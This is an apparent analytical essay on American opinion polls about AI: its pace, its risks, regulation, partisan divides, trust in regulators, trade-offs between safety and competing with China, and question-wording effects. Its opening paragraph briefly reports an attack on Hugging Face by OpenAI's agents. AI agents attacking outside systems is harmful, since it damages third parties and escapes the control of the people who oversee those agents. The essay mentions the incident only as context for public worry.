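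Answers about the speed of AI development have been just as steady. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent about right, and 2 percent too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in AP-NORC's October poll. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found a higher share, 71 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), but YouGov uses an opt-in panel. The security incidents of summer 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, may have made people more worried. However, Pew last asked its main question before that attack, and the "too fast" share was about the same in October as in February.

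### Everyday worries and catastrophic ones

People who tell Pew that AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited may be worried about anything from homework and spam to the end of the world. To find out which, Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 percent rated AI's risks to society as high and 25 percent rated its benefits as high. Pew then asked people to explain their ratings in their own words.

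Among people who rated the risks of AI as high, the most common reason was that AI weakens human abilities and connections, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025). Twenty-seven percent gave this reason, 18 percent mentioned misinformation, 17 percent loss of human control over AI, 11 percent misuse such as scams and hacking, and 9 percent job losses (New Space Economy, 2025).

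These are shares of the 57 percent. Among all adults, about 10 percent named loss of control (0.17 × 57) and about 5 percent named job loss. Yet 56 percent of adults had told Pew the year before that they were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs. The two results are compatible because people answer an open question with the worry that comes to mind first, but can choose every worry they recognise as their own from a list. Job loss is a common worry that few people put first. Loss of control came up almost twice as often, which is more than one would expect of a fear that people often treat as science fiction.

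The leading answer, about human abilities, is almost absent from the federal documents on AI. Kennedy and colleagues found that 53 percent of adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 50 percent expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Among adults under 30, the figures were 61 and 58 percent. Part of young adults' growing concern may therefore have little to do with pay or employment. It is also hard to see how a regulator could address this concern, since a safety test for a new model wouldn't stop a student from using it to write an essay.

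Annenberg asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life across its two surveys. People were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69 percent expected a negative effect, followed by children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). Medical research was the only area where a majority (57 percent) expected a positive effect.

The fullest comparison of everyday and catastrophic risks comes from a poll that Ipsos carried out for ABC News and the Washington Post on 9–13 October 2026. Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults from its probability panel, and put some of the questions to only half of them, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The shares who saw a "high risk" of each outcome from the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), were:

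- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73 percent
- the elimination of many jobs: 65 percent
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62 percent
- more economic inequality: 54 percent
- human extinction: 33 percent

Hacking could belong to either category, because someone who picked it may have been thinking of a stolen bank password or of a power grid failure across several states. The administration has also done more about hacking than about any other item on the list.

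The extinction figure looks low compared with some others. Quinnipiac's September poll found 73 percent concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll from the same month in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. By contrast, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June in which 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction.

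These results are compatible because the questions differ in how probable a person must think extinction is before saying yes. If five people put the chance of extinction from AI at 0, 2, 10, 30 and 60 percent, four of them should say AI *could* destroy humanity. The same four might say they are *concerned*, because even a 2 percent chance of everyone dying is alarming. Perhaps two would call the risk *high*, and only one thinks extinction is *likely*. A pollster could get 80, 80, 40 or 20 percent from the same beliefs, depending on the question.

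The poll figures follow the same order, with a majority for "could", 73 percent for "concerned", 33 percent for "high risk" and 27 percent for "likely". The pollsters surveyed different people in different months, and some surveyed only voters, so wording may not explain the whole spread. But the differences don't imply that any of these polls is badly wrong.

ABC's 33 percent is much better evidence than the 73 percent of how many Americans think the danger is large. The 73 percent does not show that most Americans expect AI to kill them, but it may be more relevant to questions about safety rules, since people also insure their homes against fires that most of them don't expect. Even the lower figure represents about 85 million adults who believe that a government-backed technology carries a high risk of ending the human race.

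People are less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. In the ABC poll, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but they divided almost evenly, 50 to 49 percent, over whether it was good or bad for them personally. When Gottfried and colleagues asked about the next 20 years, 40 percent expected a negative effect on society and 31 percent expected one on themselves. This may limit how hard people push for rules, since they can more easily tolerate a harm that falls mostly on others.

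### How many people want more regulation

In Annenberg's February–March survey, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent said too much, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In June and July, 68 percent said too little, an increase within the margin of error. Ipsos's October poll, which used a separate panel, found almost the same result. Two-thirds of adults said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 22 percent said it was doing about the right amount, according to WKJC's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a radio station's copy of the ABC story.

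The two probability panels agree too closely for the result to come from one unlucky sample. The view also isn't limited to people who dislike AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63 percent of heavy AI users said the government had done too little. In the spring, 43 percent of the small group who expected AI to have a *very positive* effect on the country said the same.

"Too little" can mean almost anything, however. One person may want a label on AI-generated pictures and another may want to shut down the data centres. Verasight, a survey company, asked about particular measures on 18–19 June 2026. Its 1,690 respondents came from a panel that mixes random recruitment, by address and text message, with online advertising aimed at particular groups. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), support for the three main proposals was as follows:

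| Measure | Support | Strongly support |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | 89 | 55 |
| Independent reviewers must examine the most powerful systems before deployment | 89 | 53 |
| The federal government may block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 80 | 45 |

The support totals are probably somewhat inflated. The four answers on disclosure, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100 percent, so people with no real opinion had to lean one way. Strong support is a more cautious measure, and only disclosure and independent review have majorities strongly in favor. Verasight's summary also didn't mention any drawbacks. A government power to block a system "found to pose a risk" is hard to oppose without considering how large the risk has to be and who makes the finding.

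Even so, the list is specific enough to compare with federal policy, which makes none of its three items a standing legal requirement. The nearest equivalents are the voluntary audits in the September accord and the temporary suspension of one Anthropic model.

Registered voters gave similar answers in a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October 2026, eight days after Trump signed the accord. Fifty-seven percent said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54 percent said the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Asked about threats to American workers, 84 percent named AI, more than named competition from foreign workers (74 percent), large corporations (73 percent) or illegal immigration (60 percent).

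In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, and were optimistic about what AI could do for science.

### Where the parties agree and where they part

Republicans and Democrats differ less over AI than over most political issues, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question asked. In the table's Pew and Annenberg results, each party includes independents who lean towards it.

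| Percent who… | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| are more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center (2025), June 2025) | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| see a high risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI (ABC News, October 2026) | 68 | 55 | 13 |
| say AI is bad for society (ABC, October 2026) | 63 | 47 | 16 |
| see a high risk of human extinction (ABC, October 2026) | 40 | 24 | 16 |
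| see a high risk of more economic inequality (ABC, October 2026) | 66 | 36 | 30 |
| support stricter regulation (International Business Times, October 2026, voters) | 80 | 61 | 19 |
| say government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| say government is not doing enough (WKJC, October 2026) | 80 | 54 | 26 |

Republicans and Democrats tend to give similar answers when asked only whether they have some worry about AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 percent of Republicans, 85 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of independents saw at least some risk to society from AI. Differences appear when a pollster asks for a stronger judgement, such as whether the risk is *high*, or mentions an issue the parties already fight about, the clearest case being economic inequality.

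The agreement on concern is also fairly new, and the parties reached it from opposite directions. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021, according to Tech Brew. Mahoning Matters (2025) reports that 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were mainly concerned in 2023. By June 2025, Republican concern had fallen by nine points and Democratic concern had risen by five. In between, a Republican president had taken over AI policy and the heads of the largest technology companies had drawn closer to him. People may have changed their feelings about AI in response, but surveys that don't ask for reasons can't confirm this.

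Views on regulation seem to have shifted in a similar way, but only among Democrats. In Pew's August 2024 survey, under Biden, 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. In the two Annenberg surveys and the ABC poll of 2026, between 77 and 80 percent of Democrats said the government was doing too little, as did between 53 and 58 percent of Republicans. Pew asked about what the government might do, while the later surveys asked people to judge what it had done, so Democrats' answers may partly reflect their disapproval of Trump. Still, the figures suggest that the wider gap comes almost entirely from Democrats. Most Republicans still want more regulation after nearly two years under a Republican president who opposes it.

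Results for independents are less reliable. Annenberg's press release put the share of independents who said "too little" in the spring at 72 percent, but its later topline gives 61 percent for the same survey, probably because the topline's independents include people who didn't name a party. The group also has only 162 people, so the margin of error is about 10 points.

Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump beat in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Worry about AI and the general wish for rules are bipartisan, as many commentators say, but opinion splits by party when a question names Trump.

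### Whom people trust to regulate

People who want more regulation mostly doubt that the government will do it well. Gottfried and colleagues report that in February 2026, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Over that period, Democrats became more doubtful than Republicans. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent.

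Confidence in the government seems to depend a good deal on who is running it. In March 2025, soon after Trump took office, a Pew survey found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web (2026). Yet six in ten Republicans still lacked confidence in 2026, with their own party in charge. Other pollsters get similar results. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that two-thirds of adults doubted government policy would do so, with Republicans divided, and 63 percent of voters told Fox News that they lacked faith in federal regulation of AI.

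Public trust in companies is only slightly higher or lower than trust in the government, depending on the question. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59 percent of adults lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, a smaller share than lacked confidence in the government. Gallup found that 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" in their use of AI, down from 31 percent the year before. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30 to 20 percent.

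Verasight asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 16 percent chose the companies, and 35 percent weren't sure. Forty-three percent thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

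These answers are less contradictory than they seem, because a person can expect officials to regulate badly and still not want companies to be the only check on themselves. Some of the low confidence may be a complaint that the government won't try to regulate. This combination of views helps explain why independent review is so popular, since it is meant to be a check that neither the government nor the companies control. It also casts some doubt on whether the September accord will reassure people, since it lets the companies hire the auditors.

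Many people haven't decided who should regulate AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 percent wanted the states to, but 33 percent weren't sure. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) also reported little agreement among voters on who should regulate AI. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a particular model, 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation to answer.

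Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In ABC's October poll, 26 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 19 percent the Republicans, and 49 percent neither. The parties were roughly level in April.

Trump's handling of AI is unpopular. In the October poll, 30 percent of adults approved of it and two-thirds disapproved. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 26 percent of registered voters approved and 56 percent disapproved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two polls differ mostly in how many people gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, approval was about 31 percent in October and 32 percent (26 out of 82) in November.

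Some of this disapproval probably reflects dislike of Trump rather than a demand for safety rules. ABC found his overall approval at a record low in the same month, and people who dislike a president tend to dislike his handling of most things. Ninety-two percent of Democrats disapproved of his record on AI, a larger share than said the government was regulating it too little.

Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 80 percent approved of his handling of AI. Among other Republicans, 49 percent approved and 50 percent disapproved. MAGA supporters make up about six in ten Republicans, so overall Republican approval was roughly 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 49, or 68 percent. In the same poll, 54 percent of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Those two shares add up to 122 percent, so at least a fifth of Republicans must both approve of Trump's handling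 of AI and want the government to regulate it more.

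## Polls that ask people to choose between safety, speed and the lead over China

Annenberg, Ipsos and Verasight mentioned no drawback when they asked about regulating AI, so respondents could support more regulation without weighing it against anything else. An official who believes the United States is in an AI race with China could accept all of those results and still reject the rules, arguing that they would make the country lose its lead and that respondents weren't told this.

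A *forced-choice question*, which makes people pick between two goods such as safety and speed, partly answers that objection. It tests the race framing more directly than a question about regulation alone, because people who want safety rules only if they involve no trade-off can choose the other option.

How strongly a poll tests support for AI safety depends on what it asks people to give up. Slower development is a fairly mild sacrifice, because a country can slow down and still be ahead. The administration warns about losing the lead to China. Pollsters have asked about both.

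### The Gallup survey of spring 2025

Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults online in April and May 2025, according to *Key takeaways on Americans' use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025). It asked them to choose between two priorities for the government. One was to "maintain rules" that keep AI safe and data secure, accepting that AI would then advance "more slowly". The other was to develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules.

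Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent chose the rules, 9 percent chose speed and 11 percent were unsure. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats chose the rules, as did 79 percent of both Republicans and independents. The nine-point gap between the parties is much smaller than the 22- to 26-point gaps that pollsters found in 2026 when they asked whether the government had done too little. This may be partly because Gallup's question didn't involve judging Trump.

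The question is fairer than most because each option comes with a drawback, but its wording still leans slightly towards the rules. "Maintain" implies that the rules already exist, and people tend to dislike losing a protection more than they miss one they never had. But Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement three months earlier, and few federal rules on AI safety remained. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, and Vigers and Lall note that the survey did not explore which rules people had in mind.

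Almost everyone, 97 percent, agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54 percent said the US government should write rules for private AI companies. About as many, 53 percent, wanted the companies to work out a shared set together, and 16 percent would let each company write its own. (The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some people must have picked more than one option.) The 97 percent could therefore include people who would be happy with something like the September accord.

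People had a clearer preference about testing. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for the companies themselves.

Eighty-five percent of the same respondents agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI had already begun, and 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But only 12 percent thought the country was moving ahead, while 34 percent thought it was keeping pace, 22 percent thought it was falling behind, and most of the rest were unsure.

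Most respondents wanted the United States to develop AI with other countries. Forty-two percent preferred working with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a few close allies, and 14 percent independently. Even among Republicans, only 19 percent preferred working independently. Uchida reports that when Gallup asked about particular policies, 40 percent supported more government money for AI research and 17 percent supported less regulation. Research funding, which is a way to compete without giving up safety rules, therefore had more than twice as much support as deregulation.

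Gallup's partner in the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-partisan non-profit whose mission is to position America to win the "techno-economic competition" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, launched it in October 2021 with a board of national security figures from both parties (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021). Its first report, a year later, covered technology competition between the United States and China. Michèle Flournoy, a board member and former Pentagon official, said then, in a statement reproduced by the American Economic Association, that the country had to act so that "we don't lose this competition with China".

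The survey did not come from a group that campaigns to slow AI down. If the sponsor did bias the survey, the bias would more plausibly be towards the race than against it.

The 80 percent figure is a year and a half old. Gallup and SCSP surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that trust in AI had hardly changed, while optimism about its effect on jobs, productivity and the economy had fallen. In 2025, 30 percent of people who chose the rules trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56 percent of people who chose speed. If people who distrust AI are more likely to want rules, the 2026 results give no reason to think that support for rules has shrunk.

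### Bringing China into the question

Fox News mentioned China directly in its December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters. Balara reports that eight in ten preferred a careful approach to AI to manage potential risks to the United States, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group preferred caution, though men, Republicans, conservatives and voters aged 65 and over were more likely than others to choose rapid development.

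The Fox question is a good test of how much the race with China appeals to people as a reason for speed, but a weaker test of what they would sacrifice for caution, because Fox stated no downside to the careful option. A voter could choose it and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

In May 2026, Fox asked 1,002 registered voters which should come first in regulating AI, in a question that did not mention China. Eighty percent chose protecting the public and 19 percent chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Among Democrats, 83 percent chose protecting the public, as did 77 percent of Republicans.

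The totals in the two Fox polls are almost identical, but the age gap reversed. In December, voters under 30 were more cautious than those aged 65 and over. In May, they were less cautious by 22 points, a gap too large to be explained by chance even with a small group of young voters. The most likely explanation is the change in what Fox offered as the alternative to safety. Older Americans care far more about the country's lead in AI than younger ones do, so a mention of China gives them a reason to choose speed. Younger people seem to find innovation more appealing than national rivalry.

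| Percent who… | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| say it is "very important" for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries (Uchida, 2025) | 26 | 64 |
| say it is extremely or very important for the US to lead in AI (Pew, June 2026) | 26 | 56 |
| put protecting the public before promoting innovation (Balara, May 2026, voters) | 66 | 88 |

The Fox questions also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess. But the table shows that the strongest supporters of American leadership are also the strongest supporters of protecting the public. If people saw the two goals as conflicting, one would expect the opposite.

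Change Research, a polling company, asked the hardest version of the question when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In March 2025 the company had asked 2,299 voters about a vaguer consequence, that American companies would become less competitive globally, and a majority also chose stricter rules.

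Republicans do seem less likely to support regulation when the question mentions China. In the March 2025 survey, Swartz found majorities for stricter rules in every party. For April 2026, when the question mentioned China, he reports that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, so fewer than half may have wanted it. That would be a clear drop from the 79 percent of Republicans who chose rules over speed in the Gallup survey, although Change Research asked about *stricter* rules and Gallup asked about keeping existing ones.

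In Change Research's March 2025 poll, a majority of voters also supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and a lead over China, and that most choose safety when they have to choose. *Proceed with Caution*, a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way on a July survey of 1,000 registered voters, similarly concludes that voters would give up some speed and innovation for safety, but aren't ready to freeze innovation altogether.

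### How much people care about leading

Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important for the United States to lead in AI, but fewer than half think it is very or extremely important. In its June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the country to be the world's leader in developing AI. Twenty-two percent said extremely important, 21 percent very, 34 percent somewhat, 13 percent not too important and 9 percent not at all.

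This result can be accurately reported as 77 percent who think leadership is at least somewhat important, close to Gallup's 79 percent, or as 43 percent who think it is extremely or very important. But the largest single group chose "somewhat", and those people probably wouldn't give up much for the lead.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called US leadership in AI extremely or very important. Each group includes independents who lean towards that party.

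AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 to rate each of several goals for federal AI policy. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Republicans and Democrats gave similar ratings to human control, protecting workers and innovation, but they differed more over competition with other countries, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

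These respondents didn't have to choose between the goals, so the ratings don't show which goals they would sacrifice for others. The ratings do show an order of priority that is nearly the reverse of the federal government's. Of the six goals that Ortutay and Sanders list, the public puts control near the top and competition with China last.

### How many people want both

Quinnipiac carried out its September 2026 poll in the same week as AP-NORC's and asked about safety and China separately. Eighty-one percent said safety should come before the pursuit of innovation, and 69 percent agreed that staying ahead of China was important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story. According to the story, it is unclear how people would rank competition with China against safety.

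The two percentages can't settle the ranking, but they do put a limit on how many people hold both views. Imagine that 100 people took the poll. Eighty-one put safety first, so 19 did not. Sixty-nine called staying ahead of China important. Even if all 19 are among those 69, another 50 people are left over who must have given both answers. In general, if shares *a* and *b* of the same group give two answers, the overlap is at least

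*a* + *b* − 100,

which here is 81 + 69 − 100 = 50 percent. The overlap can't be more than 69 percent, the smaller of the two shares. If the answers had nothing to do with each other, it would be 0.81 × 0.69, or about 56 percent.

If Quinnipiac put both questions to the whole sample, at least 50 percent of American adults, give or take a few points for sampling error, want to stay ahead of China and also want safety to come before innovation. They make up at least 72 percent (50 out of 69) of those who consider the lead important.

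"Innovation" is a vague term, and people can rank it second without accepting that the US would lose its lead over China. The 86 percent support for independent safety standards is a better figure for this purpose because that question mentioned slower development. At least 55 percent of respondents must be in both that group and the 69 percent.

The Gallup survey gives a stronger result, again provided that everyone answered both questions. Since 79 percent wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries and 80 percent chose rules over speed, at least 59 percent (79 + 80 − 100) held both views. Only 9 percent chose speed, so people who did were at most 9 out of 79, or about one in nine, of those who wanted the United States to be ahead.

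An official who says Americans want to win the AI race is therefore right, but that doesn't mean Americans want fewer rules. People who want both safety rules and the lead may believe the two are compatible, or they may accept that rules would slow the country down and want them anyway. The percentages don't show how many people hold each view, but both groups still want the country to lead. Most of the public seems to reject the claimed trade-off, or at least the administration's way of settling it, more than the goal of leading.

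### Whether people underrate the price

Officials could reply that these majorities want to win and don't know what they would have to give up under the rules. A Quinnipiac University poll gives this reply some support. When offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30 percent of adults wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Since 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, at least 46 percent (77 + 69 − 100) wanted both to keep the lead and to have companies slow down or stop.

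Those wishes are harder to reconcile than wanting an inspection and wanting to lead. They are compatible if China slows down as well, or if the United States is far enough ahead to wait without losing its lead. Few Americans think it is ahead. Pew found that 12 percent of adults thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36 percent thought China was more advanced, 18 percent thought they were about equal and a third weren't sure. Among Republicans, 17 percent thought the United States was ahead and 30 percent thought China was.

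This makes it unlikely that people choose safety because they share Trump's view that the lead is large. Some may choose it because they think China is already ahead and so see little to lose in ceding the lead.

Support for AI rules falls somewhat when a pollster points out their drawbacks, which suggests that some people had overlooked them. In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, while half still preferred limits.

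Rivalry has a stronger effect when the subject is weapons. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 39 percent supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). The race framing can change minds, at least where people can picture the danger of falling behind.

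Most voters still support general safety rules when polls mention the tradeoffs. Change Research told voters that stricter rules might mean losing the lead over China, and most still wanted them. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, also reports that voters chose mandatory standards whatever the alternative. Unless these results are badly wrong, ignorance of the tradeoffs can't be the main reason majorities support safety rules.

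A simpler explanation is that many people know rules may weaken the US lead but don't value that lead as highly as the administration does. Pew's and AP-NORC's ratings suggest this. Better information might win support for the administration's position among people who have overlooked the risk to the lead, but it would do little to persuade those who think leadership in AI is only somewhat important.

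These polls don't test one part of the administration's reply, because none of the questions specified how much people would have to give up for safety. "More slowly" could mean a week or five years, and ceding the lead to China could mean that the best chatbot is Chinese or that the Chinese military has the better weapons. Vigers and Lall report that 87 percent of adults think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Some of those adults might give up a safety rule if they thought the rule made such an attack harder to stop.

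Pollsters also didn't tell respondents how much safer the rules would make them, so people may have overestimated the benefits as easily as they underestimated the drawbacks. Pollsters could do better by describing a specific rule and a specific delay. A voter who would accept a three-month wait for an outside inspection of each new model might well refuse a three-year wait.

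## How much the answers depend on the wording

A sceptic can accept the percentages in these polls and still doubt that they show what Americans want. Most people rarely think about AI policy, and someone who has never considered a subject has to rely on the wording of the question to answer it. The sceptic argues that if the question sets "safety" against "fewer rules", a large majority for safety is almost guaranteed. An official who believed this could ignore the polls without feeling undemocratic.

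The sceptic is partly right, because questionnaires can inflate a majority in several ways. But each affects only some kinds of question, so we can check how much of the majority remains on the questions it doesn't affect.

### Agreeing out of habit

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. Some people do it out of politeness, others because agreeing takes less thought. Suppose 60 percent of people want an off switch for AI, 25 percent don't, and 15 percent agree with anything. A pollster who reads out "AI should have an off switch" will get 75 percent agreement. If the pollster instead reads out "AI should not have an off switch", 40 percent will agree, though only 25 percent hold that view.

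*AI Toplines* (2026) gives question-by-question results from the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Agreement was highest for statements presented without arguments for or against them. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84 percent that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, and 82 percent that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. When the same voters read arguments for and against a proposal, support ranged from 55 to 71 percent.

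Part of that difference must be due to the content of the statements, because an off switch is hard to oppose. The institute didn't ask anyone about the opposite statements, so nobody can tell how much of the rest is due to acquiescence.

An older survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published in January 2019, comes closer to a test. They asked people whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even at the risk of a worse arms race. They also asked whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, people on average weakly agreed with both, and the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05. The correlation would have been strongly negative if people had seen the policies as opposites.

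Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many people don't think the two policies exclude each other, which is reasonable, since a country can arm and negotiate at the same time. But respondents who agree with every statement would also raise the correlation towards zero. In the same survey, an overwhelming majority agreed that AI and robots "require careful management" (the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*), though it is not clear what someone who disagreed would have favoured.

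Acquiescence can't explain the results of forced-choice questions, because they contain no statement to agree with. In Gallup's 2025 survey, for example, respondents had to choose between safety rules and faster AI development, and 80 percent chose safety rules.

### Opinions made up on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an essay based on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, many people changed sides between interviews in a pattern that looked like guessing. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion and had made one up to oblige the interviewer. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*.

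Poll totals can stay steady even when many respondents have no settled opinion. If a thousand people toss coins in March and again in June, about half will get heads each time, but about half of the thousand will get a different result the second time. The share of people who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that government had done too little on AI hardly changed between spring and summer, but that doesn't show that individual respondents had settled opinions.

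People who guess split about evenly between two options, which limits how many of them there can be. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78 percent chose standards, 8 percent chose no regulation and 14 percent weren't sure. Even if everyone in the 8 percent was guessing, only about another 8 percent would have guessed the other way, which leaves 70 percent who had some reason for choosing standards. When the choice was between required and voluntary government review of new models, 65 percent chose required review and 22 percent chose voluntary, and the same subtraction leaves 43 percent. Guessing could therefore have lifted support above half on the second question but not on the first.

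The calculation assumes that people without an opinion split evenly between the options. But "guardrails" sounds nicer than "no regulation", and if these people all lean towards the nicer-sounding option, there could be more of them than calculated.

A better check is to ask people about AI without offering them any answers. For its *Focus Poll* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 adults speak into a microphone in March and April 2026. Lack of regulation was among the most common worries they raised, along with job loss and misinformation, so some people evidently want rules even when the pollster hasn't suggested them.

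Americans may have a less settled idea of what the rules would apply to. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people described AI before and after reading a definition of it, and 21 percent said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people less likely to think of AI as conscious. Someone who pictures a conscious machine and someone who pictures software that finds patterns in data could give a pollster the same answer about "regulating AI" but want quite different laws.

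### Vague rules and missing options

The word "regulation" is even vaguer. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,108 adult citizens how much regulation each of 42 industries should face, showing each person half of the list. YouGov's *Industry regulation* reports that 71 percent wanted more regulation of AI, but 69 percent also wanted more for the pharmaceutical industry, 61 percent for social media, 58 percent for gambling and 51 percent for oil and gas. Many Americans apparently want more regulation of industries in general.

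AI stands out more in the share of people who wanted *much* more regulation. Half wanted this for AI, compared with 38 percent for pharmaceuticals and 31 percent for oil and gas. Only half the sample answered about each industry, so the margin of error is about six points. AI's lead in strong support is probably real, but its two-point lead over pharmaceuticals in total support for more regulation is within that margin.

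Support also depends on what the regulation is for. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 68 percent said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety and 61 percent to ensure economic stability, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which reviews earlier research, describes public support as "generally high but conditional". Support tends to rise when people hear about a specific risk, such as misuse in surveillance.

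Leaving out a "not sure" option has a larger effect. The AI Policy Institute asked about a bill requiring safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems. Seventy-one percent supported it, 13 percent opposed it and 16 percent weren't sure. Without the unsure group, support would be 71 out of 84, or 85 percent. A week later, Verasight asked about a similar proposal without offering a "not sure" option and found 89 percent support. The missing option could therefore account for most of the 18-point gap between the two polls.

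In the survey's detailed tables (AI Policy Institute, 2026), 32 percent of people who had not voted for Trump or Harris in 2024 were unsure about the bill, compared with 16 percent of Trump voters and 13 percent of Harris voters.

### Polls that advocates pay for

An organisation that pays for a poll can choose its subject and wording, and can withhold results it dislikes. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition whose members include actors, musicians and writers, commissioned a survey in which AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than being ahead of China in technology. Jones (2026) points out in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that AI threatens those members' jobs.

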